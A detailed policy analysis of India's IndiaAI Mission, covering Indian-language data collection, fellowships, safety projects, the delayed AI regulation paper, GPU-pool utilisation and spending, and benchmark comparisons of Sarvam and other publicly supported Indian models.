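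Most of those 85 are small. About 97% of Indians reported a mother tongue among the 22 "scheduled" languages listed in the constitution. But the official categories are broad. The census counts Bhojpuri, with about 50 million speakers, as a form of Hindi, and a model trained on news broadcasts in standard Hindi may not understand a farmer who speaks Bhojpuri.

Sahdev's own test is whether something would happen without public money, and the result depends on the language. Companies have commercial reasons to collect data in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs was planning services in all 22 scheduled languages by October 2026, according to a headline in Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). A language with 20,000 speakers offers no such market, so public money would make the most difference there, though it would reach few people.

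Sahdev doesn't estimate the cost of his plan, but it need not be high. Moving 5% of the computing budget, or ₹228 crore ($24.5 million), would more than double the money for datasets. Assuming an hour of recorded and transcribed speech costs ₹5,000 ($54), this would pay for 456,000 hours, or more than 5,000 for each of the 85 languages. The actual cost would vary a lot from place to place. For a language with 10,000 speakers, 5,000 hours would mean recording half an hour from every speaker, so the project would run short of speakers and transcribers before money.

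Preserving old tapes and recording elderly speakers are the most urgent parts of the plan. Scanning court records can wait if necessary, because most of them will still exist in five years.

#### Using data people have already provided

Bhashini looks like a cheaper source. It reportedly handled around 2.5 billion requests in 2026, and Sahdev describes each one as a person bringing an Indian-language sentence to a machine. Some requests probably don't come from a person, since a government website can send thousands by translating its own pages.

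Real conversations would be more valuable but harder to use, because a person asking about a pension may mention an illness or a bank account. India's 2023 data protection law limits the use of personal data to stated purposes and requires informed consent, according to Vikaspedia's *IndiaAI Mission strengthens AI driven governance through collaboration and innovation*. The government could ask users for permission to keep their recordings, provided people who refused got the same service.

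Copyright is unsettled too. A government committee finished its first working paper on AI and copyright in December 2025 and expected the second within two months. It hadn't prepared the second by 4 October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). Until the government settles the rules, a team that scans books or broadcasts risks building a collection it can't legally share.

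### Research places and courses

The mission has fallen furthest behind on fellowships. It planned to support 13,500 students and had awarded 686 fellowships at 178 institutions by late July 2026, according to *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026). That is 5% of the target, more than two years into a five-year programme. Sachdeva gives a breakdown in a separate article on the skills pillar, though her rows add up to only 661:

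| Level of study | Places planned | Fellowships awarded | Share filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate | 8,000 | 288 | 3.6% |
| Postgraduate | 5,000 | 145 | 2.9% |
| Doctoral | 500 | 228 | 45.6% |

The mission awarded just over 200 fellowships in its first year, Storyboard18 reported in July 2025, so it added about 480 in the following 12 months. Even at that faster rate, filling the remaining places would take more than 25 years.

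Official publicity has sometimes presented the target as an achievement. Shortly before the February 2026 summit, Asianet Newsable carried a list of the mission's "key achievements" that described more than 8,000 undergraduates, 5,000 postgraduates and 500 doctoral students as "being supported". Five months later, Parliament heard that the total was 686.

A bigger budget wouldn't fix this by itself, because the skills pillar already has ₹883 crore ($95 million). Sachdeva blames the application process and a rule that limits fellowships to students at the 50 top-ranked institutions. The rule can't be quite that simple, since awards have gone to 178 institutions, but opening the scheme to more state universities would still be an easy first step. The doctoral places matter most for research, and the mission has filled nearly half of them.

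The mission has done better at opening training labs. It planned 27 labs in smaller cities and had 31 by the time Sachdeva wrote. It has approved another 543 at industrial training institutes and polytechnics, although these may not yet have equipment or students. The government has also approved 58 AI centres of excellence, which it will set up with the states and industry.

Two of the courses teach data annotation and data curation, skills that a large project to record languages would need. Together they had 5,544 registrations, and 3,161 people completed the training and 1,249 earned a certificate. The second phase could offer these trainees paid work on Indian-language data, which would also give more of them a reason to finish.

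### Safety projects and the AI Safety Institute

A shortage of money is a more likely explanation for the slow progress in safety. The mission invited a second round of proposals for its Safe & Trusted AI pillar in December 2024. It received more than 400 and chose five, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025). Many of the others were no doubt weak, but a programme that funds about 1% of the proposals it receives could probably spend more without lowering its standards much.

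Those five brought the total to 13. The projects cover reducing bias, auditing algorithms, explaining AI decisions, protecting privacy and detecting deepfakes. If the mission divided the pillar's whole budget equally among them, each would get about ₹1.6 crore ($169,000). A year later, in October 2026, the total was still 13, and the mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, said the mission would add more after the government formally set up the AI Safety Institute, according to Business Standard.

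The institute is meant to research safety, develop standards, test AI systems and assess new risks. Reports differ on whether it exists yet. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) described it in September as established, but the junior IT minister had told Parliament in July that the government was still setting it up, and Shrivastava's remark in October suggests the same. The Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) warned that if India waits, others will decide what AI safety means for developing countries.

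India doesn't need to repeat foreign tests that would work much the same there, such as those of whether a model can help someone break into a computer network. But foreign institutes have less reason to check whether a model understands a rural Tamil accent or treats loan applicants differently by caste. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, told the October event where Shrivastava spoke that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark", a standard test for comparing models.

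Even people who disagree about regulation want more testing. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of AiEnsured and a testing specialist, told Business Standard that India needs a regulator with the power to demand tests and delay unsafe releases. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs TalentiFi-X, thinks a general AI law would burden start-ups that only use other companies' models. He would keep rules for model developers voluntary until an Indian lab trains a frontier model or a deployed system causes widespread harm, but would make rules binding now for uses such as hiring, credit and public services. His first priority is the ability to test systems independently.

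Testing would also help with the government's plan for free public AI tools. Before the government approves a model that gives farmers crop advice in many languages, someone has to find out which languages it gives wrong advice in.

### The delayed consultation paper

The government moved towards AI rules during 2026 but missed its own deadline for proposing them. As late as December 2025, it preferred to rely on existing laws where possible. On 9 July 2026, MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, said the government would begin drafting AI regulation, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals' *Notes from the Asia Pacific region*.

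On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper, which was due by 7 November. He called safety the most important subject and singled out deepfakes, according to ProKerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). Business Standard reported that he wanted a "techno-legal" approach, which combines law with technical safeguards, and expected industry to do most of the regulating. Two weeks later he said that AI's risks now justified a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

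The paper had still not appeared on 6 December. MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, and Hindustan Times noted that it came amid worldwide concern about AI and encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI had announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. That news may have added to the delay but can't have caused most of it, because the paper was already four weeks late.

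MeitY's reason is understandable, but AI models will keep changing, and the ministry could publish its consultation questions now and add others later. Meanwhile, companies and the Safety Institute, which may have to run the tests, don't know which ones the government may require.

The paper would propose rules but would not fund their enforcement. That money could come from AI Mission 2.0, but the second phase has no published budget for safety or anything else. Vaishnaw has promised secure, tested tools for farmers, teachers and health workers, which implies a lot of testing. If the government spent as much on safety as in the first phase and used all of it to test tools in the 36 languages that Bhashini supports, it would have about ₹57 lakh ($61,000) for each language.

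## How much of the first phase's computing and money has been used

By early 2026, users were running about a fifth of the GPUs that providers had committed to the common compute pool, and IndiaAI had received about 4% of the mission's five-year budget. The first phase had not run short of chips or money, and a shortage of either would have made a larger second phase easier to justify. The government does not appear to have published newer totals for GPU use or funding.

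### Onboarded, installed and in use

The official total of 38,231 GPUs counts those that providers have offered and IndiaAI has accepted. Before anyone can use a GPU, the provider has to install it and connect it to the mission's portal, and IndiaAI has to assign it to an approved project.

Installation took up much of 2025. By mid-June, providers had installed just over 17,300 of the 34,333 GPUs from the first two rounds of bidding, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*. First-round providers had until 7 August to finish. The start-up Sarvam AI, due to receive 4,096 Nvidia H100s to train a large Indian model, had to wait until July for 2,592 of them, according to Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission*. The providers Jio Platforms and CtrlS also had installation delays, Outlook Respawn (2026) reported.

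The most detailed usage figures come from a letter IndiaAI sent to its providers. The Economic Times reported them, and veda.ng, a personal website, repeats them in an analysis of the mission's finances.

| Status | GPUs | Share of those committed |
|---|---|---|
| Committed by providers | 33,099 | 100% |
| Assigned to users | 12,638 | 38% |
| In use | 7,418 | 22% |

The letter probably dates from early 2026, because telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) reported the same share, a fifth, on 4 March. The committed total is slightly below the 34,333 GPUs from the first two rounds, so it may exclude the third round. Use was 19% of all 38,231 onboarded GPUs.

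In February the Takshashila Institution put the number of GPUs in use at 15,114, about twice as many. That figure may come from IndiaAI's portal, which shows a running total of GPUs "allocated". If so, it counts all the chips that users had permission to run, including any they weren't using.

Vaishnaw's figure of 13,000 seems to fit the letter. At the February summit he described the pool as 38,000 GPUs, but he also said that India already had 13,000 and expected another 20,000 on top of those. He then spoke separately of ordering 20,000 more. The letter shows 12,638 GPUs assigned and 20,461 committed but unassigned, so he may have been describing the same 33,000 chips. (The first round also included 12,896 H100s, which round to 13,000 too.)

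Providers had installed 17,300 GPUs by June 2025, but users were running only 7,418 several months later. Unless providers had withdrawn chips in the meantime, roughly 9,900 or more were installed but idle. Slow installation therefore can't explain the whole gap, though it would explain most of it if the unassigned 20,000 GPUs had yet to arrive.

Two higher totals appeared in mid-2026. On 29 June, Organiser's *India unveils 12 semiconductor projects worth Rs. 1.64lakh crore* (2026) gave a total of 45,000 GPUs, which matches no official count. Business Standard still reported "more than 38,000" a day later. In July, Outlook Respawn cited Analytics India Magazine's figure of about 62,000 for the wider IndiaAI "ecosystem". That is close to the sum of the 38,231 onboarded GPUs and the 25,000 that the ministry had wanted to add in February, so it may include chips that providers had not yet bought.

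### The GPU-hours reported to Parliament

In July and August 2026 the government told Parliament that it had sanctioned 93.18 lakh (9.3 million) GPU-hours for 237 projects, but this figure is probably incomplete or wrong. It is only 2.8% of the roughly 333 million GPU-hours that a pool of 38,000 GPUs running non-stop supplies in a year (38,000 × 24 × 365), which would mean that the pool was almost unused.

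Sarvam's reported grant of 4,096 chips for six months comes to about 17.9 million GPU-hours, nearly twice the total for all 237 projects. The price suggests that the grant was that large. The full bill was ₹246.71 crore ($26.5 million), according to reports that veda.ng cites. That is about ₹138 per GPU-hour, close to the mission's price of ₹134 for an H100 on a monthly rental.

The total also conflicts with IndiaAI's letter to providers. The 7,418 GPUs in use would reach 9.3 million GPU-hours in 52 days if they ran non-stop.

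The subsidy figures are even harder to reconcile. By May 2026, IndiaAI's portal showed a total subsidy of ₹1,326 crore. Spread over 9.3 million hours, that is ₹1,423 an hour, more than four times the full hourly price of a B200 GPU.

One possible explanation is that the total leaves out the grants to foundation-model teams. If the remaining projects all used H100s with the normal 40% subsidy, 9.3 million hours would account for about ₹57 crore, or 4% of the total subsidy, and the foundation-model teams would have received the other 96%. The Takshashila Institution put their share at "over 85%", so 96% is possible but a little high. The August reply, as reported in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*, mentions no such exclusion.

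Alternatively, an official may have written "lakh" instead of "million". With 93.18 million hours, the average subsidy would be ₹142 an hour, close to the ₹140 price of an H100 that officials gave Business Standard. That would make sense if most of the hours were on H100s and the government paid the whole bill. But Sarvam's reported subsidy of ₹98.68 crore was exactly 40% of its bill. This also conflicts with reports that the foundation-model teams pay nothing, though the government may have covered the rest of Sarvam's bill in some other way.

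The estimates vary enormously depending on which explanation is right:

| Method of counting | GPU-hours (million) | Share of one year's supply |
|---|---|---|
| The total given to Parliament | 9.3 | 2.8% |
| The same total plus Sarvam's grant | 27.3 | 8.2% |
| The same digits in millions instead of lakh | 93.2 | 28% |
| Total subsidy divided by 40% of an H100's ₹140 price | 237 | 71% |

All four rows count hours granted, which teams may use over many months, so even a correct total would not show how busy the pool was at any one time. Whether the reported unit was wrong also remains unsettled, so the GPU-hours total is not good evidence for or against a shortage. A frontier training run would need seven times the hours reported to Parliament, but only about three-quarters of the corrected total if the unit was wrong.

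IndiaAI's letter is better evidence because it directly counts the chips in use. But the count covers only one moment, and a single customer could have a large effect on it. If Sarvam was still training at the time, its 4,096 chips would be more than half of the 7,418 in use.

### Who uses the pool

By March 2026 the mission had approved 190 projects. IANS reported that 78 belonged to government bodies, 76 to start-ups and small businesses, and 27 to universities and researchers. Government bodies were therefore the largest group, although the government usually describes the scheme as helping start-ups and researchers. Projects can be any size, though, and the model-builders probably use far more computing than the ministries do.

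By July the number of projects had risen to 237, an increase of about 12 a month. IndiaAI's portal listed 197 "end users" in June, while the Takshashila Institution had counted just over 300 in February. The two sources evidently define a user differently, but both numbers are small for a pool of 38,000 GPUs.

### What users say about access

Some complaints are about the length and reliability of rentals, which the headline price doesn't show. *India's AI compute race*, a Business Standard article by Singh (2026), draws on interviews with start-up executives, researchers and cloud specialists. Abhijeet Kate, co-founder of the consultancy digiCloud Solutions, told Singh that a seven-day limit on rentals creates "real operational risk" for fine-tuning (training an existing model further for a particular job). A team whose training run takes ten days can save its progress, but it needs a second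 rental to finish.

The limit can't apply to everyone, because the mission also lists monthly prices and Sarvam's grant was for six months. Outlook Respawn reports that it applies to some fine-tuning jobs and that founders also worry about whether they can renew.

Short contracts cause a different problem for companies that run AI services. Kate said these companies often promise customers a fixed price for a long period, so they can lose money if computing costs rise suddenly. Many would prefer a predictable supply to a cheaper one. He estimated that more than 60% of the start-ups asking for GPUs want them for inference (running a finished model), although training still uses about 80% of the GPU hours.

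That pattern makes it harder to match chips to users. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs FSID CORE, the research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, said that much of the pool is better suited to inference than to training frontier models. The first round's chip mix doesn't clearly show this, since 77% of the chips were H100s or the newer H200s, although ten companies shared them.

Subbarao also wants guarantees of reliability. He cited past breakdowns at AIRAWAT, the government's AI supercomputing facility, and said researchers need service agreements they can plan around. Even when chips are cheap, a team may have to pay twice for the same work if it is interrupted.

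The interviewees disagreed about who should get the best chips. Subbarao warned that allocating them first come, first served would favour institutions already good at writing proposals. He would give researchers in multilingual AI and safety a basic allowance with little paperwork, and give start-ups more computing once they had shown results. Hari Balaji, a technology consultant at EY India, would concentrate the subsidised GPUs on a few strong teams, because training frontier models requires scale. Balaji's plan would probably put more of the GPUs to use quickly, but with fewer users than Subbarao's.

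### Why providers may sell computing abroad

By October 2026 officials expected providers to sell GPU time abroad, because Indian demand was too low to keep them profitable. An official told Business Standard that foreign customers would have to pay more than the mission's prices, which are much lower than those elsewhere. The higher rates should help providers recover their costs, but also give them a reason to prefer foreign customers. If Indian demand then grew quickly, the chips could already be committed to foreign customers. The government could avoid this by giving approved Indian users priority, but it is unclear whether it plans to.

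In early 2026 about 25,700 of the committed GPUs were not in use, yet the government wanted to add 10,000 more through a new bidding round. That makes sense only if the new chips are ones that users couldn't get, such as the B200.

Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support* refers to a "corresponding increase in demand" for GPUs as data centres grow. Demand may be rising across the Indian market, where companies can rent chips without applying to the government, but that doesn't show that all the mission's GPUs are in use.

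### Yearly budgets and spending

The mission's budgets have so far been much smaller than its five-year total implies, according to figures collected by the Takshashila Institution.

| Financial year | Type of figure | ₹ crore | Share of five-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | Actual spending | 19.24 | 0.2% |
| 2025–26 | Original budget | 2,000 | 19.3% |
| 2025–26 | Revised estimate | 800 | 7.7% |
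| 2026–27 | Original budget | 1,000 | 9.6% |
| All three years | Using the revised estimate for 2025–26 | 1,819.24 | 17.5% |

The first three of the five years account for 17.5% of the money. To spend the remaining ₹8,553 crore ($920 million) by March 2029, the government would have to budget about ₹4,276 crore in each of the last two years, more than four times the amount budgeted for 2026–27.

IndiaAI had received ₹400.94 crore ($43 million) by 9 February 2026, according to a parliamentary reply quoted by veda.ng. Subtracting the 2024–25 spending leaves roughly ₹380 crore for 2025–26, less than half of the revised estimate, with seven weeks of the financial year left. In July, Outlook Respawn still put the figure at about ₹400 crore. The revised estimate for 2026–27 should come with the next Budget in February 2027.

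These payments also show that most of the computing subsidy had been promised but not yet paid. The Takshashila Institution describes more than ₹1,100 crore as "disbursed" by early 2026, but IndiaAI had received only about a third of that for all seven pillars, so the ₹1,100 crore must be the amount granted.

The five-year total is unlikely to run out, but a single year's budget could. If users claimed all ₹1,326 crore of the subsidies granted by May 2026 in one year, the bill would exceed the 2026–27 budget. The planned GPU purchase could also use up a year's budget. At the average price from earlier rounds, the government would pay about ₹1,007 crore a year for 10,000 GPUs, before users' contributions. It would then need a larger yearly budget to pay for anything else, even with most of the five-year total unspent.

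### Why the first phase has used so little

A slow start explains the first year well, because the portal opened in March 2025, the last month of the 2024–25 financial year, and there was almost no computing to subsidise before then. Other new government schemes have also started slowly. The government cut the 2025–26 budget of the Research, Development and Innovation scheme, which will finance technology companies through loans and equity, from ₹20,000 crore to ₹3,000 crore. This was an 85% cut, compared with 60% for the IndiaAI Mission.

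This explanation is weaker for 2026. By the time IndiaAI's figures came out, the portal had been open for about a year and many of the installed chips had no user.

Spending is low because the mission has so far subsidised only the hours that people use, though this doesn't explain why chips are idle. If 7,418 GPUs ran for a full year, the usual 40% subsidy would come to about ₹299 crore at the average lowest bid of ₹115 per GPU-hour. If every chip were an H100 and the government paid the whole bill, the cost would be about ₹910 crore. Either amount is a small part of the ₹4,563 crore set aside for computing over five years. More money for the same scheme would change little unless more people used it.

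That leaves slow approval and weak demand, which are hard to separate. According to IndiaAI's letter, users had been assigned 5,220 chips that they were not running. Slow approval can't be the main obstacle for these chips, because their users had already been approved. Some users may have had data or software to prepare. Others may have struggled to pay their share, which is ₹66 lakh ($71,000) for 100 H100s for a month. telecomlive lists users' finances among the causes of low use, along with slow installation and slow allocation.

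The 20,461 unassigned chips are a larger problem, and the cause is less clear. Takshashila suspects that bureaucratic delays are keeping users away. In October, officials pointed to weak demand, but they have a reason to blame customers instead of their own procedures. Delays can also look like weak demand, because a founder who expects to wait six weeks may never apply.

The most likely explanation is a combination. Late installation held back use in 2025, and after that too few teams wanted the available chips on the mission's terms and could pay for them. Better data could show which part matters most:

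| Data the government could publish | What it would help explain |
|---|---|
| GPUs installed, assigned and in use each month, by type and data centre | Whether the idle chips are ones that users need |
| Applications received, refused and withdrawn, with waiting times | Whether approval or demand is the main limit |
| Approvals that lapsed before work began, with reasons | Whether users can afford their share |
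| GPU-hours granted and used, including by foundation-model teams | What the 93.18 lakh figure covers |
| Spending by pillar, including unpaid bills | Whether low spending comes from low use or late payment |

Much of this should be easy to produce, because IndiaAI's list of users already has columns for the date of each grant, the number and type of GPUs, the provider, the subsidy and the length of the project. A long queue for large groups of H100s or B200s would justify buying more of them, even if smaller chips were idle. If the queue is short, the second phase would do more good by simplifying applications or helping start-ups pay their 60% share of the cost.

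## What the publicly supported Indian models can do

The first phase has committed most of its computing subsidy to a handful of AI models. By 8 October 2026, teams building foundation models held only 16 of the 304 approvals on IndiaAI's portal but about 83% of the promised subsidy, or ₹1,058 crore ($114 million) of ₹1,275 crore. Researchers, students and fellows together had 0.8%, and some researchers had grants of ₹18. *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* (Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, 2026) cites these figures from an analysis by the news site ThePrint. If the models are no better than ones India can download for free, there is little reason to fund more of them in a second phase.

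### How the government chose the teams

MeitY invited proposals on 30 January 2025, ten days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. The call was open to start-ups, researchers and entrepreneurs who would build models using Indian datasets, according to the government's National e-Governance Division (NeGD, 2025). It drew 67 proposals at first, according to *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI*, and eventually more than 500.

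The government first chose Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up. By mid-2025 it had added Soket AI Labs, Gnani.ai and Gan.ai, as Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models* reported. According to *India AI Mission Builds Foundation with 38K GPUs* (2026), the list had grown to 12 teams by February 2026, including Tech Mahindra's Maker's Lab and BharatGen, a consortium led by IIT Bombay.

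By July there were 20 proposals, 12 for large language models and 8 for small ones. ANI reported that the small models are for particular fields, such as healthcare, and were at various stages of development and use. In August the government described the 12 large models as "large multimodal models", which handle images or sound as well as text, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*. The label does not fit all of them, since Sarvam's two main models handle only text.

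The government does not appear to have published how it scored the proposals. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan criticize the mission for relying too heavily on committees, and say the members need to understand the economics of an AI business as well as the technology.

### What a team receives and owes

Accounts of the terms conflict. In 2025, Outlook Business reported that the government would pay all of these teams' computing costs. But *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar said in November 2026 that about 20 start-ups had received GPUs at a 40% discount, and that the government had paid the cloud providers, not Sarvam. *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), from the government's Press Information Bureau, puts the "financial and compute support" for Sarvam at ₹246.72 crore ($26.5 million). That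 matches the full bill for Sarvam's 4,096 chips, although the recorded subsidy was only 40% of that bill.

The government may have covered the rest of Sarvam's bill in return for shares. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that the government is set to take 1% to 2% of the company through convertible instruments (investments that later turn into shares) linked to the subsidised computing, and puts the company's value at $1.5 billion. If the government subsidised 40% of the bill and paid the other ₹148 crore in return for shares, it would get about 1.1% of Sarvam. Sarvam would then have paid nothing in cash, and Kumar's 40% figure would still be correct. The government does not appear to have confirmed this arrangement, and a stake based on the full bill, about 1.8%, would also fall within the reported range.

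A government stake in Sarvam lets taxpayers share in the company's success but doesn't give anyone the right to use its models, which Sarvam chose to publish.

### The models released so far

Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) describes the two models as India's largest trained from scratch. Sarvam announced them at the February summit and released the weights in March, according to Open Source For You's *Sarvam Releases 30B And 105B LLMs Under Apache 2.0* (2026). The Apache licence lets anyone use, change and sell them.

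| Model | Developer | Parameters | Languages | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 30B | Sarvam AI | 32 billion | 22 Indian languages and English | March 2026 |
| Sarvam 105B | Sarvam AI | 106 billion | 22 Indian languages and English | March 2026; update in November |
| EKA-1 | Soket | No figure in the announcement | 22 Indian languages and English | 4 November 2026 |
| Dhīr 2B and 5B | ZenteiQ | 2 billion and 5 billion | No figure in the announcement | 4 November 2026 |
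| Chariot-1 | Chariot Artificial Intelligence | No figure in the announcement | Covers 12 Indian scripts; speech in 10 Indian languages and English | 26 November 2026 |

Both Sarvam models use a "mixture of experts". Much of each network is divided into 128 blocks, the "experts", and the model uses only a few of them for each token. The 105B model uses about 10.3 billion parameters per token and the 30B model about 2.4 billion, so both need little computation for their size.

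Sarvam trained the smaller model on 16 trillion tokens and the larger on 12 trillion, according to Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*. The text included code, mathematics, web pages and a lot of machine-written material. Sarvam concentrated on the ten Indian languages with the most speakers, and its current guide for developers, *Sarvam-105B*, lists only those ten and English. The other 12 languages in the table probably get weaker support.

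By the usual formula, the main training of both models took about 10²⁴ operations in total. That is 1% of 10²⁶, a level that many of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below. At 40% efficiency, the training would have taken roughly 675,000 GPU-hours, less than 4% of the 17.9 million granted to Sarvam. The rest of the grant was for experiments, writing synthetic data, later stages of training and speech models. The chips may also have run at less than 40% efficiency or stood idle for part of the time.

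Sarvam says it developed and ran every stage of training in-house. NVIDIA says its engineers helped build the models and that Sarvam trained them with NVIDIA's software libraries. The models are still Indian, since Sarvam controls the weights and the data, but a team with less help might struggle to repeat the work.

The other releases are harder to judge. Madgula (2026) reports in *All About India's Indigenous AI LLM Models* that BharatGen and Gnani.ai unveiled models in February. The government describes BharatGen's as multilingual and Gnani.ai's as speech-to-speech, meaning it takes spoken input and produces spoken replies. The government's July update to Parliament listed both and a video generator from Avataar AI among the mission's main results, but gave no test scores.

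Soket designed EKA-1 for mathematics, code and reasoning, and the company's chief executive says the model suits banking and cybersecurity. ZenteiQ's Dhīr models can search documents and answer questions about them offline on a phone, which would be useful to soldiers or officials in remote areas. IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026) gives no test scores for EKA-1 or the Dhīr models.

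Chariot Artificial Intelligence is one of the first four teams the mission selected, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). No company of that name was among the four in 2025, so Chariot is probably Gan.ai under a new name. Chariot's most interesting idea is to map 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts onto a shared alphabet of 350 letters. A word that Hindi and Bengali share is then spelled similarly in both, so the model can apply what it learns in one language to the other. The team reports a 5% to 8% improvement in Indian languages for the same amount of computing.

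### How Sarvam compares on general tests

Sarvam published its own comparison of the 105B model with three open-weight rivals of similar size. GLM-4.5-Air comes from the Chinese company Z.AI, GPT-OSS-120B from OpenAI and Qwen3-Next-80B from Alibaba. These are six of its 14 tests, with scores out of 100:

| Test | Sarvam 105B | GLM-4.5-Air | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 81.7 | 81.4 | 80.8 | 82.7 |
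| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 78.7 | 75.0 | 80.1 | 77.2 |
| AIME 25 (competition mathematics) | 88.3 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 87.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming puzzles) | 71.7 | 59.5 | 72.3 | 68.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 45.0 | 57.6 | 50.6 | 34.5 |
| Tau2 (customer service using tools) | 68.3 | 53.2 | 65.8 | 55.0 |

These are good results for a first attempt at this size, but GPT-OSS-120B, which had been free to download since August 2025, did better on eight of the 14 tests.

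Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, ran its own tests and published the results on 2 April 2026. Its Intelligence Index combines several tests into one score:

| Around 100 billion parameters | Score | Around 30 billion parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (US) | 33 | GLM-4.7-Flash (China) | 30 |
| Mistral Small 4 (France) | 27 | Nemotron Cascade 2 (US) | 28 |
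| GLM-4.5-Air (China) | 23 | Qwen3 30B (China) | 22 |
| INTELLECT-3 (US) | 22 | Qwen3 32B (China) | 17 |
| Sarvam 105B | 18 | Sarvam 30B | 12 |

In Sarvam's table, Sarvam 105B beat GLM-4.5-Air on 13 of 14 tests, but Artificial Analysis put it five points behind. The choice of tests explains at least some of the difference. On a set of hard tasks done by typing commands, Sarvam 105B succeeded 1.5% of the time and GLM-4.5-Air 20.5%. But Sarvam 105B scored higher on agentic tasks as a group, 25 to 21, which is consistent with Sarvam's own strong result on Tau2.

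The models' results on a test of factual knowledge that deducts points for wrong answers are more worrying for public services. Sarvam 105B scored −60 and Sarvam 30B −72, because both usually guessed when they lacked the answer. A pension helpline shouldn't rely on what the model learned in training, but could reduce the problem by making it answer only from official documents.

#### The November update

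Sarvam released a new version, Sarvam-105B-1711, on 22 November. It averaged 73.9 on eight tests of conversation and tool use, almost level with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (74.0) and well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna (66.3). Kanchwala reports that the results come from Sarvam's internal testing and that a user on X compiled the averages.

This is the best evidence that an Indian model can match a current foreign one on general work, though Flash-Lite is one of Google's cheap, lightweight models. Artificial Analysis had not scored the update on the current version of its index by late November, according to its page on Sarvam.

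Price is the stronger selling point. Sarvam charges ₹10 per million input tokens and ₹25 per million output tokens. The post on X compared $0.15 per million tokens for Sarvam with $0.85 for Flash-Lite. The $0.15 is probably an average, since ₹25 is about $0.27 and a mix of three input tokens to each output token would come to almost exactly $0.15. On those figures, Sarvam would be more than five times cheaper, but its prices are introductory and run only to the end of 2026.

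### Do they beat foreign models in Indian languages?

Claims that Indian models have beaten the world's best usually concern narrower tasks. *India's Sarvam AI Surges Ahead of Global AI Leaders*, from the national accountancy institute ICAI, says that Sarvam outperformed Gemini and ChatGPT. It describes two products, Sarvam Vision, which reads text from scanned documents, and Bulbul V3, which turns text into speech. These results don't show that Sarvam has a better chatbot than Google, though both products would be valuable in a country with millions of handwritten records and many people who can't read easily.

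Sarvam also compared the 105B model with larger rivals: DeepSeek's R1 from May 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. All were at least nine months old when Sarvam released its weights, and Sarvam acknowledges that they are "previous-generation" models. The 105B model scored 49.5 on web research, against 28.3 for the next best, but only 45.0 on fixing software, against 68.1 for o4-mini. LLM Stats' *Gemini 3 Flash vs Sarvam-105B Comparison* (2026) shows it behind the newer Gemini 3 Flash on all four tests it could compare.

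MeitY makes an even narrower claim for Chariot-1, that its shared alphabet needs up to 2.5 times fewer tokens for Indian text than OpenAI's GPT tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Fewer tokens make a model faster and cheaper to run in Hindi or Tamil, but they don't make its answers more accurate. MeitY didn't specify in its announcement which OpenAI tokeniser the team used for the comparison. The choice affects the result because OpenAI cut its own token count for Hindi by nearly two-thirds when it changed tokenisers in 2024.

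#### Sarvam's language test

The main evidence on performance across Indian languages is a test that Sarvam designed. Its researchers wrote 110 prompts in English, covering everyday chat, science, mathematics and coding, and translated them into all 22 scheduled languages. Each translation appeared in both the language's own script and Roman letters, which many Indians use when typing on their phones, for a total of 4,840 prompts. Google's Gemini 3 compared pairs of answers and picked the better one based on fluency, correct use of the language and script, usefulness, and length. Sarvam 105B won 90% of its comparisons on average, and the 30B model won 89%.

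Such a large margin is probably not due to chance, and Sarvam deserves credit for publishing the prompts so that others can repeat the test. The test has three weaknesses. Its questions are translated from English, which makes them easier to understand than those a farmer would ask in her own words. Gemini may miss mistakes in a language like Santali that a native speaker would notice at once. Rival models lose points for language when they give the right answer in the wrong script, which a single instruction might fix.

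There appear to have been no independent tests of these models in Indian languages in 2026. Artificial Analysis included no such test in its April results. The mission has spent most of its computing subsidy on models for Indian languages, but it appears to have no neutral measure of how well they work in those languages.

### Who uses the models

Sarvam uses the 30B model in Samvaad, its platform for automated phone and chat agents, and the 105B model in Indus, its assistant. The Press Information Bureau says Sarvam's conversation service had handled more than 100 million interactions. That figure came from the company's website on 20 February 2026, within days of the new models' announcement, so older models must have handled most of those interactions.

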